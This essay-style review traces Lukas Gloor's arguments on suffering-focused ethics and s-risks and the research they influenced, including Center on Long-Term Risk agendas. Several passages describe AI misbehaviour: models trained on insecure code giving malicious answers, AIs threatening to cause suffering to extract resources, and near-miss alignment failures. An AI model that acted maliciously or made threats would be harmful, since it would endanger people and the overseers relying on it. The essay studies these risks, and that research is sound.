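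A commenter on the essay objected that the category groups people who would act very differently. Someone who thinks only suffering counts might want to end the world, whereas someone who gives suffering slightly more weight might want humanity to survive and settle the stars. The commenter added that the second person agrees with classical utilitarians about nearly everything. Gloor replied that once forecasts are included, most views fall into two clusters, with the views in each recommending similar projects, and that giving suffering slightly more weight would put someone in the upside-focused cluster.

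This answers the commenter's example, but people with downside-focused views can still disagree sharply about extinction. In a later comment, Gloor called the distinction crude and said some plausible views might not fit on the spectrum.

### Creating paradise or preventing the worst

To show why downside-focused altruists should concentrate on s-risks, Gloor imagines that business as usual continues indefinitely in 10% of possible futures, with suffering only on Earth. In another 10%, civilisation spreads through space and creates astronomical suffering. He compares a project that would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering with one that would shift one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual.

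Let B be the amount of suffering in a business-as-usual future and A the amount in an astronomically bad one. The paradise project removes 0.10B of expected suffering and the prevention project removes 0.01(A − B), so prevention does more once A is greater than 11B. Gloor is thinking of civilisations that span galaxies, so A would be far larger than that. If A were a million times B, reducing the probability of astronomical suffering by one in ten million would achieve about as much as the paradise project.

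The calculation counts only suffering. Someone who values happy lives would also credit the paradise project with the happiness it creates, and a paradise could span galaxies too. For that person, the answer depends on how happiness and suffering compare in weight and probability. The example also assumes both projects are feasible, but nobody knows how to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering by a whole percentage point.

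The 10% figures are only illustrative. Gloor thinks futures this bad are very rare and most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain happiness. But he is not optimistic about utopia either, and estimates that a near-ideal civilisation in space is about 40 times less likely than the many outcomes with much less happiness. He says he might raise his estimate to as much as 10%, given space colonisation, if he saw developments like many countries outlawing factory farming or a major breakthrough in alignment.

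An s-risk may therefore consist of misery within a largely happy civilisation. How altruists prevent it then matters, because almost everyone could support a targeted solution that removes the misery and keeps the happiness, but few would support one that removes both.

### Would preventing extinction increase suffering?

If humanity died out, it could not spread suffering through space. It also could not relieve suffering elsewhere, but the universe looks empty, so Gloor thinks downside-focused altruists have more to lose than to gain from space colonisation. Extinction caused by AI is an exception, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would probably colonise space itself.

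Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would set technology back. Gloor estimates that 80–93% of large catastrophes of this kind would only delay space colonisation, because some people would survive and eventually rebuild. They would still have domesticated crops and animals, and metals mined by earlier generations. He admits that he is mostly deferring to others on this question and that it is the part of the essay he knows least about.

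He also says that preventing all such catastrophes would make space colonisation 10–20% more likely. This is true only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, for example, preventing it would raise the probability of colonisation by about one or two percentage points, and only if colonisation were otherwise certain.

It's also unclear whether preventing a catastrophe would increase or decrease suffering. Let C be the expected suffering if civilisation continues on its current path into space, and R the expected suffering if a rebuilt civilisation colonises space instead. If 80% of catastrophes only delay colonisation, the expected suffering is 0.8R if we let one happen and C if we prevent it. Prevention therefore reduces suffering if R is more than 25% greater than C. If 93% only delay colonisation, R only has to be about 8% greater.

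Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse, but tentatively judges the difference too small. Nobody can estimate the quality of a hypothetical civilisation to within 8% or even 25%. His evidence therefore supports calling this work unpromising for downside-focused altruists, but gives little reason to call it harmful.

Gloor nevertheless says that people with suffering-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction. As in his defence of tranquilism, he appeals to respect for other people's goals, and hardly anyone welcomes extinction. He also gives a practical reason in his reply to a commenter. Two altruists might agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering but disagree about how well the future will go. If that disagreement justified sabotage, they would undermine each other despite sharing the same values. Gloor even accepts reducing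 extinction risk as part of a fair compromise, with work on s-risks to offset any harm.

His first reason is not about suffering, so it won't persuade someone who thinks only suffering matters. That leaves them with the practical argument that cooperation achieves more. The commenter was right that people in the downside-focused cluster may disagree about why extinction would be wrong, even if they all decide against causing it.

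### The case for survival

Later that year, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that preventing extinction is good from most perspectives that judge actions by their consequences. Brauner had commented on Gloor's essay, and Gloor commented on theirs.

Extrapolating from today's world did not settle whether space colonisation would be good or bad. One model gives it a positive value if each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative value if the weight is the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals relatively more weight.

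Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more confident about what future people would want. Future people may share our considered values, or care about things that leave us indifferent, but they are unlikely to want exactly what we find terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect them to spend more resources on creating good things than on creating bad ones. This does less to answer Gloor, because much of the suffering he fears would be a by-product of pursuing other goals. Factory farmers, for example, want cheap meat, and animals suffer as a result. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this problem, but think that even a little concern for the beings affected could prevent much of the harm.

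They also point out that if humans went extinct, another species or an alien civilisation could colonise space, perhaps with less compassion. Space may also already contain suffering that humans could relieve. In a rough estimate, they give this a 20% chance and assume that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving it. They also assume that altruists command 40 times as many resources as people who want to cause harm. On these numbers, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it created.

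Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, and the figures are guesses. More importantly, the estimate counts only suffering that people create on purpose. Including suffering that arises as a by-product, such as that of sentient workers, could easily reverse the result.

Their argument about smaller catastrophes is more relevant to Gloor's position. Measures against pandemics or nuclear war also prevent disasters that civilisation would survive, and a damaged civilisation might develop AI in an arms race or with worse values. They estimate that this benefit adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Gloor had considered the same effect and thought it too small to change the overall conclusion.

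The two essays agree more than their headings suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that on the most sceptical downside-focused view, targeted work against extinction is probably "somewhat unexciting or neutral", but they think preventing extinction by AI looks positive even on that view.

### Alignment and near misses

AI alignment could prevent suffering as well as extinction. Gloor expects a superintelligence with compassionate goals to accept some inefficiency to avoid creating workers or simulated minds that suffer. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, for example, or use slightly less capable robots that are happy most of the time.

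But alignment work can also change how AI fails. A near miss is an alignment failure in which an AI's goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that could produce much suffering. An AI with a random goal does not value minds for their own sake. Humans do, so an AI with almost human values might create many more minds, and a mistake about their welfare would then matter enormously.

Besides the botched attempt to create happy minds from his AI essay, Gloor describes several ways this could happen:

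- An AI might faithfully follow the values of people who hate some other group, or give everyone a vast share of the universe, including a few sadists.
- Its designers might fix a definition of suffering too early, leaving out insect-like digital minds or characters in elaborate virtual games.
- A hostile AI might threaten to do terrible things unless an aligned AI gives up its resources. The threat works only because the aligned AI cares about what humans care about.

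Gloor thinks most failures of this sort would involve about as much suffering as an ordinary unaligned AI, but that the worst might involve far more. He doesn't estimate how much more. Suppose, for illustration, that in nine out of ten cases where alignment work makes a difference, it replaces an unaligned AI with one that causes no suffering, and that in the tenth it produces a near miss. The work would then increase expected suffering only if the near miss involved more than ten times as much suffering as the unaligned AI.

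Gloor judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to s-risks, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He therefore favours worst-case AI safety, which prioritises the approaches least likely to fail in the ways that cause the most suffering.

One such approach is to build AI systems that let people correct them, which gives humans more time to notice mistakes. Another is to train a system on what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time, instead of on quick reactions. Gloor also suggests starting with a low-impact AI that helps prevent arms races and keeps the world stable while people decide what to do next. Because an unfinished version of human values could produce a near miss, he agrees with Yudkowsky that early systems should not try to specify those values completely.

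He also recommends research on bargaining and decision theory, which might help AI systems reach agreements that benefit everyone instead of making threats. He finds AI policy appealing because careful and cooperative development would also be good from every perspective.

Much of this would also appeal to people who mainly hope for utopia. Gloor expected them to agree with downside-focused researchers on most technical work, as long as researchers did not feel strong pressure from short timelines. Under that pressure, someone aiming for utopia might accept a small risk of a terrible near miss for a better chance of success, while a downside-focused researcher would not.

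### Cooperation under moral uncertainty

Many people are unsure whether their values are downside-focused. Gloor suggests that they should support a mix of projects that both downside-focused and upside-focused people value, such as AI safety, international cooperation and concern for non-human minds. The mix might still include a project that one side dislikes if it benefits the other side much more than it harms the first.

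One way to decide under moral uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected value across all the views one finds plausible. Gloor gives this method only limited weight because upside-focused views attach enormous value to utopia and so would nearly always win. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its plausibility. This protects minority views, although someone who thinks the size of the stakes should matter will see that protection as a flaw.

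Gloor considers cooperation an even better reason for compromise, because it also applies to people who are certain of their values. They should favour projects that others also value and be more reluctant to pursue ones that others oppose. He takes from Kant and Parfit the idea that people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone in a similar position. If both sides followed such a policy, each could gain more from the other's help than it gave up.

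### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Some effective altruists argue that uncertainty is itself a reason to make preventing extinction a top priority (the option-value argument). If humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether to colonise space, but extinction would permanently remove that choice.

Gloor replies that descendants wise enough to make this decision well would already have avoided most bad futures. He worries about futures in which compassionate people lose control and nobody can then change course.

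Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree and illustrate the point with made-up numbers. Suppose good and indifferent actors are equally likely to control the future. On a disvalue-focused view, space colonisation is worth −10 under good actors and −100 under indifferent ones, so the average is −55. If the good actors can decide against colonisation, their −10 becomes 0, but the average improves only to −50.

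*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023), an EA Forum post, develops this reply. Its author argues that people in a dystopia would probably lack the power or the motivation to end it, since otherwise it would not be so dystopian. The post also quotes the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who notes that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between settlements could make later coordination very difficult. Like Gloor, the author concludes that some resources should go towards making the future better, and does not suggest increasing the risk of extinction.

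One commenter doubted that reflection would be enough even if humans stayed in control, because people might think carefully and still accept vast suffering in exchange for great happiness, or endorse severe punishment.

Gloor gives option value some weight. Even a thoughtful civilisation might have some risks of suffering left to reduce. It might also learn that there is more suffering elsewhere in the universe than we think. And if many people come to hold upside-focused views after long reflection, this may be a sign that the future is better by those standards than it now appears. Gloor thinks these points make survival considerably more important for someone who finds upside-focused views fairly plausible, but not for someone who gives them only a small probability.

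### Surviving and flourishing

More recent writers also question whether survival deserves so much attention, but mostly from an upside-focused perspective. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill compares two goals. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), also from Forethought, approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying the two.

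Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, is expected to achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of that value (0.2 × 0.1). Guaranteeing that civilisation reaches the best future if it survives would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much.

This compares complete solutions, and MacAskill admits that Flourishing may be much harder to improve. He concludes only that the two goals are of roughly similar priority. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* goes further and ranks improving good futures above reducing existential risk at the margin. The EA Forum held a debate week on this choice in March 2025, and Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* reopened the discussion in April 2026.

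Downside-focused altruists also care so much about the quality of the future because, in this model, increasing the chance of survival makes the total worse if the expected value of a surviving civilisation is negative. Kruus challenges the common assumption that the long-term future is good on average in *Axiological Cluelessness*. In the *Discussion Thread* for the 2025 debate, one participant thought the future could be very bad if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock.

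MacAskill takes s-risks seriously, but suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority. He estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, far below Gloor's threshold. Even at a weight of 10, Gloor's population with 1% of lives in misery would have a net value of 89 per hundred lives. He also expects bad things to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones, and doubts that anyone knows how to reduce s-risks effectively.

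MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and be open to correction, whereas Gloor would wait before giving AI a full set of human values.

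## Influence on s-risk research

Before Gloor, the essayist Brian Tomasik worried that a civilisation spreading through space would take suffering with it. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) described how settlers might carry wild animals to other planets, or run simulations of evolution and war detailed enough to contain minds. It also described "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger AI that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering. He argued that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could also cause much of this, because it would need intelligent robots, engineers and experiments. Gloor's argument about AI workers is similar.

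Tomasik put the chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would increase total suffering at about 70%, but he advised against fighting it. He expected the people who develop the technology to hold most of the power, so he thought suffering reducers would gain more by letting them go ahead in exchange for safeguards. He compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of that game, the best strategies never betrayed the other player first.

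Tomasik also considered whether humans should colonise space before less compassionate aliens do. Suppose colonisation is worth −0.5 under human values and −1 under alien ones. If there is a 50% chance that humans lose control and the results are as bad as under alien values, colonisation from Earth is worth −0.75. Staying home is worth −1 times the probability that aliens come instead. Going first therefore reduces suffering only if that probability is above 75%, which he found hard to believe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz later counted other possible colonisers as a reason to prevent extinction, but on these numbers that reason would hold only if such colonisers were quite likely.

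In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik had already called AI safety and policy a very important area for altruists. Gloor added a fuller moral case and argued that efforts to shape AI can have unusually lasting effects. Tomasik revised his essay until July 2019, so its current text doesn't prove that every idea in it came before Gloor's.

### Defining the risk

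Two joint papers brought the case into research. David Althaus and Gloor wrote the first, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They object that the established term "existential risk" lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering, and in a footnote they credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" for such futures.

"Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority," by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, originally defined s-risks as risks of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. In the version last edited in August 2019, the suffering has to be significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that our actions could affect. Suppose we expect future suffering to be a million times Earth's total so far. An event that adds a thousand times Earth's total is an s-risk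 on the first definition, but it would hardly count on the second because it adds only 0.1% to the suffering we already expected.

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. The tickets are worth buying only if one expects more happiness per unit of suffering than one thinks is needed to compensate for it. Someone who expects 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, but thinks it takes 100 to compensate, should spend the money on improving the tickets instead. This position is an early form of the downside-focused category that Gloor introduced in 2018.

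They concede that the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is plausibly quite a bit larger than one, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They were arguing against prominent effective altruists who had privately estimated it at a million to one. One of their reasons is that many different scenarios could produce astronomical suffering, so at least one may be fairly likely to occur even if each is improbable. If there were ten independent scenarios, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 18%. But the scenarios are not independent. Several require artificial sentience, for example, so none of those could occur if it were impossible.

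### Superintelligence as cause and cure

The second paper, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), appeared in the computer science journal *Informatica*. In it, Sotala and Gloor kept the original definition of s-risks and claimed that they are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

Their argument about severity starts from individuals. In a survey of hospital patients with serious illnesses, most rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. If there are fates worse than death for a person, there may be fates worse than extinction for a civilisation. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes, which can overlap:

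- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, part of the population at some time suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

People with almost any moral view would prefer to avoid all of these, but classical utilitarians might accept the first two in exchange for much more happiness elsewhere or later. The mostly happy population in Gloor's 2018 essay is an outcome of the first kind only. So the broad agreement that Sotala and Gloor hope for is weakest in the case that mattered most to Gloor's argument about priorities.

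A superintelligence in sole control could prevent some of these outcomes. Without one, competition might favour anxious or unhappy digital workers if they are more productive. Cruel people might fill virtual games with sentient characters who exist only to be hurt. But a badly designed superintelligence could also cause suffering, in much the same ways Gloor described in his essay on AI. Sotala and Gloor reprinted this part from a 2016 essay by Gloor on AI safety.

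They also offer a reason to expect AI workers to feel bad more often than good, which Gloor's essay on AI left open. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggested that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and resources. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might therefore have more use for negative emotions. The suggestion is clever, but it applies a hypothesis about human emotions to machines that may have none.

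Even an AI that cared about happiness could be dangerous. Bostrom estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising space. A utilitarian AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than delay to design better ones.

Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work, since most people don't want anyone to suffer on this scale. They also propose giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. They advise against making reducing suffering the fallback goal, because other AIs could then create suffering to blackmail the AI. They cite the advice from Yudkowsky that Gloor repeated in 2018, and add that a small error in an AI with a full description of human values could make it maximise the opposite of those values. Finally, they call for research into what suffering is,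 biologically and computationally.

Their case that s-risks are as probable as extinction is much weaker than their case about severity, because they describe plausible routes to s-risks but don't estimate the probability of either s-risks or extinction.

### What later writers kept

Max Daniel, then at FRI, introduced the idea to newcomers at a 2017 effective altruism conference in Boston. The published talk, *S-risks* (2017), uses the revised definition and refers readers to Althaus and Gloor for more depth. The Effective Altruism Foundation linked to Gloor's 2018 essay when it set up a fund that year, and again in its plans for 2019 and 2020.

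DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the subject, is the fullest record of which of Gloor's ideas lasted. DiGiovanni quotes Althaus and Gloor's definition of s-risks, and cites Gloor's essays when discussing the importance of AI, suffering-focused ethics and simulations of evolution. He says the case for prioritising s-risks has generally rested on three premises: that we should try to influence the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering should be among our top priorities, and that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst outcomes. He credits these premises to Gloor's 2018 essay and later work by Baumann.

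DiGiovanni uses Baumann's classification of s-risks, which sorts them by intention. Incidental s-risks are side effects, agential ones are deliberate, and natural ones, such as wild animals suffering on distant planets, happen without anyone's involvement. Gloor's examples of workers and simulated ancestors are incidental, while his examples of sadists and threats are agential. The classification makes it easier to see what might help. For instance, better values could prevent side effects, but guarding against people who want to cause harm requires limits on who gains power.

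DiGiovanni rejects two of the 2017 paper's main claims. He thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. He also thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive, because it could give malevolent people control over a powerful technology, produce near misses, or create an AI that spreads sentient life without preventing its suffering. Gloor was already moving in this direction in 2018.

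Others developed the moral argument but left out most of the argument about AI. Vinding, who had criticised Gloor's focus on AI in 2018, published *Suffering-Focused Ethics* in 2020 and *Reasoned Politics* in 2022. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page lists him and Baumann, whose book *Avoiding the Worst* is an introduction to s-risks.

Gloor's terminology also spread, including "upside-focused colonist curse", his term for the argument that space colonisation favours upside-focused values because people who want to create more good things have more reason to expand. But Tomasik had already noted that the people who go on developing the technology will tend to be those who want to colonise space.

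### From indifferent AI to malicious AI

In 2020, CLR centred its research on conflict between AI systems. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposed using game theory, international relations and machine learning to prevent such conflict. War and threats had been only one part of Gloor's case, though he had recommended research on bargaining. His other scenarios, such as suffering workers and simulated ancestors, became less important. There is a good reason for this change, since an indifferent AI causes suffering only if doing so happens to be useful, whereas a threat to cause suffering works because the other side wants to prevent it.

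The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now has two main research agendas. According to its *Research* page, Clifton's agenda still influences the one on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. Suppose two AIs each demand 60 of 100 units of resources and go to war, which leaves each with 10. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, each will get 40 instead. Both would gain without lowering their demands. But making a clash less damaging also gives each AI more reason to demand too much.

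The other agenda concerns the personalities of language models. Jan Betley and colleagues, including a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, up to half the time for some models. CLR wants to know how such traits arise and how to prevent them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats spite, sadism and a desire to punish as the most concerning traits, and considers an indifferent AI preferable to a malicious one.

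In 2016, Gloor worried mostly about indifferent AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has moved even further from this focus in the past year, and its *Summer Update 2026* reports a decision to concentrate on malevolent personas. The update also describes early tests of whether AI models would make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, though very few people at CLR work on this agenda.

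The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still holds a version of Gloor's moral premise. On its *About us* page, CLR says that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. This is weaker than the intuition that nothing can compensate for torture. The essays are less prominent than they were. An earlier menu on CLR's website listed *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* and the paper by Althaus and Gloor under "Fundamentals", a heading that is missing from the 2026 menu. The persona agenda doesn't mention Gloor.

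Some CLR researchers have also questioned the focus on the far future. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé argue that people should set aside consequences they have no idea how to assess, and conclude that this favours helping in the near term. If they are right, the argument for focusing on AI because it could shape the next billion years is much weaker, unless someone can show how to influence AI in a way that makes that future better.

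### Gloor's later views

Gloor later wrote about population ethics and moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people value. DiGiovanni cites Gloor's 2022 idea of a "minimal morality", under which people have a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others who get nothing in return, even if they take no position on the value of creating new lives.

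This is a less demanding basis for preventing s-risks than tranquilism, because it doesn't require anyone to deny that happiness is good in itself. It also fits Gloor's later doubts about the downside–upside distinction. But it gives less guidance about how much to sacrifice to prevent suffering, the question he tried to answer in his earlier essays.

### Beyond a small group

Most of the people who explicitly built on the essays knew one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Tomasik as an adviser and Baumann, Clifton and Daniel as trustees, and does not list Gloor. Citations between members of the same organisation show that the essays shaped its thinking, but they are weak evidence that the essays persuaded outsiders.

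S-risk research has drawn some wider interest. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, interviewed Sotala for *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's *S-risk*. But the further reading in *S-risk* is by Althaus and Gloor, Baumann, and Tomasik. The Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* lists only two effective altruist organisations that mainly research how to prevent s-risks, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

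CLR's researchers and fellows have had more influence on mainstream AI safety than Gloor's arguments have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a major report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues on conflict and other dangers from interacting AI systems, has 44 authors, at least five of whom had been researchers or summer fellows at CLR. Betley and colleagues published their work on insecure code in *Nature* and presented their findings as a problem for alignment in general. Researchers can find both publications useful without accepting any of Gloor's claims about the priority of suffering.

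The essays have had even less visible influence on academic philosophy. DiGiovanni cites Gloor and Vinding for suffering-focused ethics as a whole, but for the procreation asymmetry he cites the philosophers Teruji Thomas and Johann Frick, who were contributing to a debate that Narveson had started more than forty years earlier.
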